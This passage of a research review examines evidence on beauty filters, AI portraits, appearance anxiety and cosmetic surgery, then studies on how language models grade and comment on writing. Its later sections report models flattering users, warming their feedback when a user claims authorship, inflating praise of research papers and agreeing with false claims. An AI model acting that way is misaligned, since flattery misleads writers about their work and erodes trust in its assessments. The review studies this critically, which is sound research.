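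An avatar experiment by Fiedler and colleagues can't show that a realistic self-portrayal is harmless, although the review presents it as a case with none of the harms of a beauty filter. The researchers scanned the bodies of 60 people and showed them either a lifelike virtual copy of themselves or a generic figure. People identified more with their own copy and estimated its weight more accurately. These were the main outcomes. The researchers recorded self-esteem and worries about body shape to see if they affected those judgements, not to see if the avatar changed them.

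Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry had 32 students and recent graduates do group tasks over video, once with their real faces on screen and once with Memoji, Apple's cartoon avatars. Self-esteem was 1.05 standard deviations higher with the avatars, a very large difference. This may be because the avatars hid people's faces, since participants said they felt less self-conscious. But eight of the 32 said their avatar showed their ideal self, and the review suggests that avatars help by bringing people closer to their ideal. If that is right, the study is poor evidence that idealisation causes the harm.

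The best test would randomly assign people to see an idealised or an unidealised picture of themselves. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz did this by comparing the slimming filter with the blue tint, and their results support the review. Niu also did this and found that the idealised picture made people feel better. The review doesn't include that result because it excluded dissertations. Excluding them makes quality easier to check, but it can also bias a small literature towards findings of harm if journals favour those findings.

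The review's claim is plausible, but these studies don't establish it. They are better evidence against the broader idea that any altered picture of oneself is harmful. The effect also seems to depend on what a person wants from the picture, which a designer can't fully control.

### Portraits made by an image generator

Image generators could produce a stronger effect than filters, because they can give the user a whole new portrait with better skin, lighting and clothes. Some evidence of a contrast effect comes from research using pictures of other people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), participants rated four real job candidates and then saw profiles with real, retouched or AI-generated faces. The researchers had chosen AI faces that averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, whereas real faces in an earlier test averaged 2.99. People who saw the AI faces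 then gave the real candidates lower ratings.

People might judge their own face just as harshly after seeing an AI portrait of themselves, though they have more reason to be generous to themselves than to a stranger, and they may feel that some of the portrait's beauty belongs to them. Research on AI headshots doesn't settle this because it has mostly surveyed viewers. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), for example, 817 American adults rated AI headshots higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but the study did not measure how the people in the pictures felt.

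The closest experiment on users themselves concerns identity rather than looks, and no participant uploaded a photo of their face. Guan (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, recruited Chinese-speaking adults who had recently used generative AI. One group wrote 80 to 150 words about their own character, values or plans, and ChatGPT turned the text into a picture. A second group did the same for a fictional person or a neutral subject, and a third looked at a ready-made AI image.

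Guan measured self-concept clarity, meaning how clear, consistent and stable people's beliefs about themselves are. It was slightly higher in the group with pictures of themselves, by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. The difference persisted two to three days later, a longer follow-up than in the filter experiments, so the effects of a single picture, or of the task around it, can outlast the session.

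The picture may not have caused the benefit, though, since writing about oneself could make anyone's self-image clearer. Guan included a fourth group that wrote a self-description and got no picture, but kept it out of the main tests. The benefit also seemed to depend on people recognising themselves in the image. They might not recognise themselves in a portrait with a different jaw and flawless skin, however much they like it.

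## Longer-term evidence on anxiety, body dysmorphia and cosmetic surgery

The filter experiments each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether briefly feeling bad in front of a screen leads to months of worry, a psychiatric disorder or cosmetic surgery. Most of the evidence on those outcomes comes from questionnaires answered only once. The main exception for beauty filters is a Chinese study in which the same women answered questionnaires twice, six months apart.

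### Worry, disorder and questionnaire scores

Appearance anxiety is a lasting worry that one's looks fall short of social standards and that other people will judge them harshly. Unlike body dissatisfaction, it centres on what other people might think.

Body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) is a psychiatric condition in which people are preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that is slight or that others can't see. They may think about it for hours a day, and check mirrors constantly or avoid them. For a diagnosis, the preoccupation must also cause serious distress or disrupt daily life, and must not be better explained by another illness, such as anorexia.

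Ateq, Alhajji and Alhusseini (2024), in *The association between use of social media and the development of body dysmorphic disorder*, asked 1,483 Saudi adults who used Snapchat or Instagram seven questions, including one about spending a lot of time covering up physical defects. The researchers counted the 24.4% who scored at least 11 out of 21 as having BDD, but a short questionnaire can't establish all the criteria for a diagnosis.

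The researchers put the worldwide rate at about 2%. If the true rate in their sample was the same, then even with a questionnaire that caught every real case, only one in twelve of the people flagged would have the condition. The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers recruited through social media and because clinicians miss many cases. But two other Saudi surveys they cite found rates of 4% and 8.8%. Differences in questionnaires and samples probably explain much of this wide variation.

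The same caution applies to the San Diego student survey described in the previous section. Soman and colleagues report that 18% of participants passed a cutoff for probable BDD or an eating disorder. Passing the cutoff is a good reason to offer someone a clinical interview, but it doesn't establish that they have either disorder.

### Six months of anxiety and filter use

In *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, published in September 2026, Dinghui Ma and colleagues twice surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35. All regularly used Weibo, Douyin or Xiaohongshu, three large Chinese platforms. Each time, the women rated their appearance anxiety and three habits: using beauty filters, searching for beauty advice, and posting pictures of themselves to get likes and comments.

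The researchers then fitted a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones. For filters it amounts to two equations:

later anxiety = a × earlier anxiety + b × earlier filter use

later filter use = c × earlier filter use + d × earlier anxiety

The model also adjusts for age, education and body mass index. If b is above zero, then among women who started out equally anxious, those who used filters more were more anxious six months later. If d is above zero, then among women who started out using filters equally, the more anxious ones used them more later. Both were above zero, and so were the matching coefficients for the other two habits:

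| Habit | Earlier anxiety predicting later habit (95% interval) | Earlier habit predicting later anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Using beauty filters | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) | 0.45 (0.34 to 0.55) |
| Searching for beauty advice | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) |
| Posting pictures for feedback | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.40) | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.60) |

These figures are in standard deviations. If two women were equally anxious at the start but one used filters a standard deviation more than the other, the model predicts that the heavier user will be 0.45 standard deviations more anxious six months later.

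Average anxiety across the whole group fell from 3.38 to 3.10 on a five-point scale. The coefficients describe which participants ended up more anxious than others, so they don't show that filter users became more anxious. For filters, the path from habit to anxiety looks larger than the path from anxiety to habit, but the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance.

Filter use in the first survey correlated more strongly with anxiety six months later (0.57) than with anxiety at the time (0.46). It also predicted later anxiety better than earlier anxiety did (0.47). This pattern is odd because correlations usually weaken as the time between two measurements grows. A harm that builds up slowly could produce it, but the result needs replication before anyone relies on its exact size.

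The bigger problem is that there were only two surveys. A woman's score on any one day has two parts:

score = her usual level + a temporary difference

Suppose some women are lifelong worriers, and their worrying makes them both fret about their looks and retouch their photos. A single anxiety score is an imperfect measure of this temperament because it also reflects how a woman felt that month. Her filter use is further evidence of her temperament, so it will help predict her later anxiety even if filters have no effect on her.

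With three or more surveys, researchers can estimate each woman's usual anxiety and filter use, then check whether she is more anxious than usual after a period of using filters more than usual. Ma and colleagues had only two surveys, so they instead assumed that stable differences between women made up 25%, 40% or 55% of the variation in scores. The links stayed positive and statistically significant under each assumption.

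That is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers also had to assume how strongly the stable parts of anxiety and filter use are correlated, and they used the correlation between the raw scores. If people who are anxious throughout their lives are more consistently heavy filter users than that correlation implies, filters would explain less of the link. The study didn't measure depression, low self-esteem or perfectionism, any of which could raise both anxiety and filter use.

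### Whether knowing about editing helps

A natural remedy is to teach people that the faces they see online are edited. Ma and colleagues measured this kind of media literacy with six statements, such as "I know that appearance images on social media have mostly been digitally altered". They expected media literacy to weaken a process in which appearance anxiety goes with fear of other people's judgement, and that fear leads to more filter use and the other two habits.

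They found no reliable sign that it weakened the first link in the chain. The study had only about a 62% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, so it could have missed a small benefit.

More surprisingly, in an unplanned analysis of the second link, anxiety was associated with later filter use through fear of judgement among women with high media literacy (indirect effect 0.08, interval 0.03 to 0.16). The indirect effect was about zero among women with low media literacy. Perhaps a woman who knows that everyone else edits their pictures feels that posting an unedited one will put her at a disadvantage.

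The researchers tested the second link for all three habits, and only filter use showed the pattern. The result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for three tests, but they hadn't predicted it and it went against their theory, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It also doesn't show that media literacy is useless. In the first survey, women with higher media literacy were less anxious (a correlation of −0.44) and used filters less (−0.47). Those correlations can't show whether literacy protected them, and nobody in the study was taught media literacy.

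### Surveys of filter users

Larger surveys agree that filter use and distress go together, but they are weaker evidence about why. The surveys by Garg and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, published as *AI Beauty Filters, and Appearance Self‐Esteem*, covered 468 people on several social media platforms and 312 users of a single app, BeautyPlus Cam. Soman and colleagues give these coefficients for heavier filter use:

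- 0.650 for a worse body image;
- 0.388 for fear of others judging one's looks;
- 0.252 for lower appearance self-esteem.

Garg and colleagues write that filter use "significantly contributes to" these problems, but their design can show only that the two occur together. They surveyed each person once, and their statistical model assumes that filter use leads to distress. They also recruited only filter users, so their results can't show how users compare with people who never use filters. The Chinese panel gives some reason to think that part of the association runs the other way, since anxious women in that study later used filters more.

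The Saudi survey did include non-users. Among people who took selfies, the average score for worry about physical flaws was 4.7 out of 21 for those who never used filters, 4.9 for those who rarely did, 5.8 for those who sometimes did and 8.6 for those who always did. If filters caused the worry in proportion to use, one might expect a steadier rise. The jump in the last group would also make sense if people already preoccupied with a flaw can't bear to post an unfiltered picture. But Ateq and colleagues didn't adjust these averages for sex or age, so some of the gap may reflect differences in who uses filters most.

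### "Snapchat dysmorphia"

The claim that filters lead people to seek cosmetic surgery became popular under the name "Snapchat dysmorphia". Allure Philippines' *Is the Future of Beauty Being Enhanced or Distorted by Filters?* credits the term to Tijion Esho, a British cosmetic doctor, who used it for people seeking procedures to match their filtered selfies. The term entered the medical literature in August 2018, when Susruthi Rajanala, Mayra Maymone and Neelam Vashi published a short opinion article in *JAMA Facial Plastic Surgery*. The article contained no new patient data, and Snapchat dysmorphia is not a recognised diagnosis.

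The 2018 article's main statistic has since been reported differently. According to Allure Philippines, the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery says that requests influenced by selfies rose 13% from 2015 to 2017. The 2018 article cites what seems to be the same finding as a rise from 42% to 55% in the share of surgeons who saw patients wanting to look better in selfies. We can infer little from that 13-percentage-point rise about the number of requests, because a surgeon who saw one such patient counts as much as a surgeon who saw a hundred.

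Another of the academy's surveys, reported by Good Morning America, has the same limitation. Of the surgeons surveyed, 62% said patients wanted surgery because they were unhappy with their social media profile, and 57% said patients wanted to look better in selfies. These figures are good evidence that many surgeons have met such patients.

### Attitudes and operations

Studies of the public mostly measure acceptance of cosmetic surgery, meaning how favourably people view it and whether they would consider it. In the Saudi survey, people who always filtered their selfies scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on acceptance than those who never did. Time spent on Instagram and Snapchat was not significantly associated with acceptance. If the association with filtering is real, it seems to have more to do with editing one's own face than with time spent on the apps.

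*Social media exposure and its association with acceptance of cosmetic surgery*, a 2026 survey of women in Jazan, also in Saudi Arabia, had similar results. Users of photo-editing apps scored 5.33 points higher than non-users on an acceptance scale, and women who posted selfies scored 3.70 points higher than those who didn't. The paper also cites a 2024 national Saudi study in which taking selfies daily had no significant link with wanting surgery, but people who wanted to look more attractive in selfies were nearly three times as likely to consider it. That last comparison is close to circular, since both answers express a wish to look better.

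Some young people themselves link photo editing to cosmetic surgery. In interviews described by the University of Newcastle, 19-year-old Amber described many plastic surgeries as "one step further than a filter". Freya, 20, said she had wanted to change her real body ever since she began editing it in photos. These accounts make it plausible that editing photos leads to surgery, but people can be wrong about why they want something.

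There is less evidence on timing. *The Impact of Social Media on Health Behaviors, a Systematic Review* cites several studies that followed people over time, in which heavy engagement with appearance-related content predicted more interest in cosmetic procedures. *They are more beautiful than me!* describes an experiment that primed women with passive TikTok use, and concludes that such use increases both envy of other women's bodies and willingness to consider surgery. Both findings are mainly about looking at other people, and neither isolates the effect of seeing one's own face improved.

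Many people who view surgery favourably never have any, so figures on actual operations would be more informative. Practitioners performed 34.9 million aesthetic procedures worldwide in 2023, of which 15.8 million were surgical. *The Association of Self-Compassion and Social Networking Site Use* attributes these figures to the International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery and reports a rise of 40% in four years. Filters spread during the same period, but clinics were also recovering from the pandemic, and changes in prices and incomes could also have contributed, so a worldwide total can't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to filters.

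PsyPost reports on a study that did survey participants about past procedures, and more of them had undergone one after the pandemic began than before. That comparison has a similar weakness, because lockdowns changed much more than social media use.

Whether filters encourage cosmetic surgery matters most for people with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). Ateq and colleagues cite a German study of 2,510 people in which those with BDD were more likely to have had cosmetic surgery. They also note that patients with BDD are often deeply dissatisfied with the result, and then want another procedure or start to worry about a different feature. If filters push even a few people with BDD towards an operation, the harm to them could be serious.

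### Patients who bring AI-generated pictures

Patients can now bring surgeons a realistic AI-generated picture of the result they hope for. So far the published discussion of this is mostly surgeons' opinions. Balagam (2026) interviewed three plastic surgeons for *Is Your AI Nose Job Setting You Up For Disappointment?* One of their complaints was that consumer filters apply a generic, idealised nose without any data on the patient's bones.

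Image editors also often change more of the face than the user requested, as Ilyosbekov's facelift tests showed. A patient with such a picture may expect one operation to produce changes that would need several, or that surgery could not achieve.

The pictures might also be useful. The changes made by TikTok's Bold Glamour filter resemble the aims of lip lifts, brow lifts and nose surgery. PsyPost reports that the researchers who measured these changes suggest such tools could help patients and surgeons agree on what to expect. Researchers could test this by randomly giving patients either a generic AI picture or a simulation based on their own anatomy, then comparing the two groups' expectations before surgery and their satisfaction a year later. Researchers can't rely on surgeons' impressions, because surgeons are more likely to remember a patient with an impossible picture than one whose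 picture helped.

### Null and mixed results

A virtual-reality study described by The Week in 2026 found no significant relationship between Instagram use and concerns about body image. The 95 participants were young adults, mostly white, university-educated and living in Italy, who had used Instagram for an average of 7.6 years. They filled in questionnaires, tried to sense their own heartbeat, and took part in illusions that could make another face or body seem like their own.

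People who had used Instagram for longer felt more strongly that another face belonged to them. Those who used beauty filters felt more in control of a virtual body, but few participants used filters, and the researchers call that part of the analysis exploratory. The researchers suggest that years of looking at similar, idealised faces may blur the line between self and others. This is speculative, since people prone to such illusions may instead be drawn to Instagram.

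The null result is some evidence against the idea that everyone who spends years on Instagram ends up disliking their body. But with 95 people, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one of up to about 0.2 in either direction. The study is even weaker evidence about beauty filters, because so few participants used them, so it doesn't contradict the Chinese panel's findings on filter use.

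Other work suggests that reactions to filters vary. *The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem* (Theuvenet, 2026), a small master's project, found no difference in self-esteem between filter conditions. *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?* (Zhang, Hao and Li, 2026) reports interviews with 45 Chinese filter users aged 18 to 44. Some retouched their pictures moderately and aimed for a natural look, while others avoided their unedited pictures or came to depend on filters. The average effect across such a mixed group could be close to zero even if a minority were badly affected.

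### How to settle the direction of cause

Ma and colleagues recommend surveying the same people at least three times. That would be a clear improvement, but it couldn't rule out that a single event, such as a break-up, changed both anxiety and filter use.

A randomised trial could, and the same trial could test both directions. Researchers would recruit regular filter users and randomly decide two things for each person: whether their beauty filters are switched off for six months, and whether they receive treatment for appearance anxiety. This produces four groups:

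| | Filters stay on | Filters switched off |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment yet | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Treatment for anxiety | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If filters cause anxiety, groups 2 and 4 should end up less anxious than groups 1 and 3. If anxiety drives filter use, group 3 should want to use filters less than group 1. The phone could record each attempt to open a filter, which is more reliable than asking people to remember. People who keep their filters could lose an unrelated camera effect instead, so that everyone gives something up. Monthly questionnaires would show when any change began, and clinicians could interview everyone at the start and end without knowing who is in which group.

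About 800 people would need to finish such a trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in anxiety. That would be far too few to study BDD or surgery. At a rate of 2%, only about 16 of the 800 would have BDD. To measure effects on cosmetic surgery, a platform would have to randomly assign default filter settings to many more consenting users, and researchers would have to follow their medical records for several years.

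## Writing feedback that overpraises

Flattery is easier to measure in feedback on writing than in pictures of faces, because examiners have long graded essays on fixed scales. Studies that compare models' grades with those of human graders find that models tend to overrate weak school essays and underrate strong ones, and that many models are harsher than people on average. Inflated ratings are clearer when models review research papers, or when users say that the work is their own.

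### Adding "I wrote this"

In Sharma and colleagues' test, a model comments on the same text with and without a claim such as "I wrote this", so the test needs no panel of examiners. Naveed and Fain repeated it with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, using arguments, poems and mathematical work. A second model judged which comments were more positive. The table shows how often the comments made with the user's claim were judged more positive, excluding ties. If the claim had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

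| User's statement | Ordinary model | Model told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The user's opinion of the work affected the comments even more than authorship did. An instruction to put accuracy first weakened both effects but removed neither. These figures measure how often the comments became warmer, not by how much. As in Sharma and colleagues' test, nobody graded the texts.

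Another method is to plant faults in the writing. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) used short stories with known writing problems. Under its criteria, feedback that only praises a story with remaining problems is not good. This makes overpraise easy to identify, although planted faults may be easier to spot than those in a real draft.

### Ranking and calibration

A grader can put essays in the right order and still give nearly all of them the wrong grade. Ranking is the order, and calibration is the match between the grades and the measured quality. Suppose an invented grader, A, reports 66 + 0.25 × the true grade, and another, B, reports 40 + 0.25 × the true grade:

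| True grade | Grader A | Error | Grader B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76 | +36 | 50 | +10 |
| 60 | 81 | +21 | 55 | −5 |
| 80 | 86 | +6 | 60 | −20 |

Both graders rank the essays perfectly, and their grades have a correlation of 1 with the true grades. But grader A gives the weakest writer a grade 36 points too high. If the pass mark is 70, that writer passes, as would anyone with a true grade of 16 or more. Grader B fails all three writers, including the one whose true grade is 80.

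The number added at the start sets how generous a grader is overall. The multiplier, 0.25, shrinks a real difference of 40 points to 10. This compression flatters weak writers relative to strong ones, whether the grader is generous or harsh. Grader B grades 5 points too low on average but still overrates the weakest essay.

A teacher who knew grader A's formula could recover the true grade as 4 × (reported grade − 66). That works only if the grader reports small differences. If it rounded to the nearest ten, the essays worth 40 and 60 would both get 80, and the teacher couldn't recover their true grades.

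### How current models grade essays

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 models on argumentative essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 16. Human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Each model received the official rubric but no examples. The 18 models with openly available weights graded 1,000 essays each, and four Claude models from Anthropic graded the first 50.

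The open models used a narrower range of scores than the human raters, giving 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the humans. Essays that people scored 1 received an average of 2.15 from the models, and essays that people scored 6 received 4.00. Kimi-K2.6 had an average error of almost zero but used a narrow range like the others, so checking only its average error would have missed the problem.

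Some of this pattern would appear even with perfect graders, because essays with the lowest possible score were often graded by a strict rater. A rough calculation from the published agreement between human raters suggests that a second person would give those essays about 1.5 on average, well below the models' 2.15. It also suggests that a second person would give the top essays about 5.2, far above the models' 4.00, though only ten essays in the sample scored 6.

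Length explains some of the disagreement. Human scores had a 0.73 correlation with word count, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model overrated the shortest fifth of essays by 0.52 points and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. Longer school essays are often better, but the human raters may also have rewarded length for its own sake. If they did, part of the apparent flattery of short essays is due to human raters grading them too low.

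Rangel and Davalos also measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large misses count most. Two human raters reach 0.745 with each other on these essays. The open models scored between 0.27 and 0.60, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748. The strongest models may therefore already agree with a human rater about as well as another human does. But the sample was only 50 essays, so the plausible range for Fable is 0.59 to 0.85.

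Adjusting a model's scores to the human scale helped less than the formula for grader A might suggest. The best open model gave whole-number grades, and adjusting them using even 400 human-scored essays didn't raise its agreement with human scores above the original 0.60. Averaging three models' scores and adding essay length raised agreement to 0.758 with 100 human-scored essays, because the combined score distinguished essays that a single model had given the same grade.

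### When models are too harsh

Twelve of those 18 open models gave lower scores than the human raters on average. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found even harsher grading in an audit of 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them were harsher than the human raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores, and Meta's Llama 3.3, the only lenient model, averaged 30 above.

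All 12 models were about equally good at ranking, with correlations to the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose a grader by its correlation would therefore miss the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient models.

The Brazilian scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and their raters may have been generous. Sunkavalli's English essays are a better test of harshness because two trained raters graded each one. Eleven models scored these essays, which came from four tests, and every model was harsher than the trained raters on every test. The two raters differed by about 1% of the scale. Rewording the English rubric changed which models were harshest, so severity depends partly on the instructions.

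Harsh grades can do obvious damage when there is a pass mark. With the mark set at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays in the set even though their human scores would have passed them. Model updates can also change grades, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had. A student who resubmitted an unchanged draft after the update could easily conclude that it had become worse.

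Sunkavalli also checked whether the models flattered weak writers. On the Brazilian essays, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Chance alone produces some of this compression, so Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other's. The compression remained on two of the four tests, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Compression is common, but a school would have to check for it on its own assignments.

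None of these models had a user to flatter, because the essays' writers were not in the conversation. Rangel and Davalos also told each model that it was an expert rater. A model that is strict in that role may still be generous to a student who says "I wrote this". The obvious next experiment is to run a grading test with and without that sentence and compare both sets of grades with a panel's.

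### Research papers, stories and business ideas

Models are more clearly generous when they review research papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared models' ratings with human ones for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave 168 of the papers from 2023 an average score of 6. The models gave 95 of these an 8, 47 a 6, and 26 a lower score. The conference's rating scale had no 7, which exaggerates the jump, but the models still rated more than half the papers higher than the human reviewers did, and about one in seven lower.

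*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sorted papers into quality bands using one human review, then compared the remaining human reviews with reviews written entirely by language models. Sorting by a separate review is a good precaution because chance then affects both sides of the comparison equally. Scores in the machine-written reviews were substantially higher in every band and barely rose with quality, a pattern that closely resembles grader A's.

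AI reviewers are also generous in their wording, though models differ a great deal. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted ICLR reviews with phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". Such phrases appeared in 94% of reviews by a Llama model, 42% by a Qwen model, 32% by a GPT model and 23% by people.

It is unclear why models are harsh on schoolchildren and generous to scientists, but the human graders may explain much of the difference. Conference reviewers know that most submissions will be rejected, while school raters make allowances for a 12-year-old, and a model may not adjust for either.

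For fiction, the main finding is that models favour machine-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's scores for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and it strongly favoured stories written by AI. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar bias for research papers. People judged the 15 pairs in which a model most favoured the AI-written paper over a matched human one. They preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. Those were the most extreme pairs, so they are weak evidence about the average pair. But a writer who lets a chatbot rewrite a story and then asks for a grade may get a higher one just because the text is machine-written.

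A more basic problem with business ideas is that experts don't agree on the right score. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas, on criteria such as technical validity and market size. The experts disagreed substantially about exact scores, but less about which ideas belonged in a broad selection. A chatbot that rates a plan one point higher than one expert does may therefore agree with another, though calling a hopeless plan brilliant would still be flattery by any of their standards.

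### Praise in the comments

Most people who show a chatbot a draft get written comments rather than a grade. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) gives an example from an essay about overthinking. The teacher proposed looking for the essay's "central focusing idea" and then mapping which parts were necessary. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote that the essay "effectively explores" its theme and suggested expanding it. A student would reasonably infer from Mistral's comment that the essay already had a clear focus.

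Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the praise in models' replies with what each contribution warranted. Praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models most often overstated how insightful a contribution was. Excessive praise was more common when the user asked "What do you think?", which is close to what anyone seeking feedback on a draft has to ask. GPT-5.4's rate roughly doubled, from 7.1% to 15.2%.

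Praise in words, much like grades, varies less than it should. In the tenth of cases that warranted the least praise, GPT-5.4 gave 0.43 on the researchers' scale when 0.04 was warranted. In the tenth that warranted the most, it gave 1.87 when 8.12 was warranted. It therefore overpraised people with little to be proud of and underpraised those who had far exceeded expectations. The exact amounts depend on a formula that the researchers fitted to their own judgements, and the contributions were mostly short answers and statements rather than drafts.

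### Praise and agreement inside a model

A developer who stops a model from agreeing with false claims might expect the flattery to stop too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives reason to doubt it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over replies that contained lavish praise, did the same for replies without it, and subtracted:

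praise direction = average with praise − average without praise

They used the same method to find one direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both, so moving along it hardly changes a model's position along the other two.

They then added a multiple of one direction to the model's internal numbers while it produced a reply. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points on average and the rate of either kind of agreement by at most 0.4. The false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points and the other behaviours by about 1 point. The separation was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

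This is good evidence that the two behaviours can be separated, but the praise was artificial. The researchers had inserted phrases such as "You are fantastic" into answers to simple sums and factual questions, and they didn't distinguish deserved praise from undeserved. Turning down this direction would probably reduce both kinds. For grader A, it would lower the 66 but not change the 0.25, so the best writers would lose praise they had earned.

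Naveed and Fain's results show a similar separation in outward behaviour. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to agree with users in almost all circumstances. Its accuracy under repeated challenge was 8.7%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet its comments became warmer after "I wrote" in 80.8% of comparisons, hardly more than the ordinary version's 79.5%. The instruction to put accuracy first reduced both problems. The same fix can therefore work on separable behaviours, but developers have to test each behaviour to know whether it does.

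### What praise does to effort

Psychologists studied feedback from people long before chatbots existed. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who received it did better than about two-thirds of those who got none. But more than a third of the effects were negative.

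Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that information about success and information about failure had different effects on average, so their results don't support the idea that criticism caused the failures. The finding counts equally against the ideas that praise always motivates and that candour always does. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because information about success can be true.

In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues studied inflated praise by having 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a Van Gogh painting at a Dutch science museum. Each child then received a note that supposedly came from a professional painter. The children were randomly assigned to read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", "You made a beautiful drawing!", or a note that didn't mention the drawing. They then chose four times between drawing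 an easy picture and a hard one from which they would learn more.

Compared with plain praise, inflated praise had no overall effect, because it led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer hard pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The harm was statistically clear only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem, roughly the lowest tenth. The benefit was clear for about the top third. This difference accounted for about 4% of the variation in children's choices.

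The researchers think this happens because "incredibly" sets a standard that the child then fears missing. Children with low self-esteem found the inflated note as sincere as the plain one, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Adults also seem to give more of this praise to the children it may harm. When 712 adults wrote praise for imaginary children, 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for the others.

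This experiment supports only limited conclusions about chatbots, for three reasons. Nobody judged the drawings, so "inflated" praise was strongly worded but not necessarily undeserved. The experiment measured one set of choices within minutes, not how hard the children worked or how well they drew. And an adult who gets comments on a report from software may not feel watched the way a child might by a painter who is keeping the drawing.

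*The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) reviews evidence that praise of the person, such as "You're smart!", can also backfire in children with low self-esteem. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models mostly praise the work and seldom the person, so the findings on inflated praise are more relevant to writing feedback.

### Experiments with AI feedback

Naveed and Fain's writing experiment, whose main result appears in the first section, is the most direct test of generous AI feedback on people's own work. They randomly assigned 198 people to one of four versions of an AI model, ranging from accuracy-first to extremely agreeable. Each person drafted two emails unaided, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Participants then consulted the model at least twice about each email and revised it.

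People who used the accuracy-first model added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 for those who used a mildly flattering one. The difference was statistically significant, but the final emails were no better. Quality rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale in all four groups. Every group received feedback, so revising alone may have produced the improvement.

The grader was also a language model, and many models give scores in a narrow range. If this one did, it would have made any real difference between the groups look smaller. A short complaint about headphones also leaves little room for serious mistakes.

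There is some evidence that sycophancy harms learning, though it concerns agreement with mistakes more than praise for work. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help hindered people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports better revisions in a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, but that result is for the feedback as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the praise in it.

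Researchers have measured AI overpraise of writing fairly well, but they have hardly studied its effects on writers. Some fear that it makes people revise less, avoid difficult work or stop improving, but this is mostly inferred from research on praise from other people, which has mixed results.

A direct test could use the design of *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025). Participants in that study wrote a text, received critical comments with or without an AI-written positive summary, saw a randomly assigned overall score, and then revised their text. This design separates the effect of a kind tone from the effect of a high score. Having a panel grade the texts as well would show which scores were inflated.

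### The case for encouragement

Feedback can't help someone who stops writing or stops asking for it. In Naveed and Fain's separate experiment on policy discussions, people rated the accuracy-first model 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable one 4.47. An anxious student who found a writing assistant less respectful might close it, and the students most likely to do so may be those who most need another draft.

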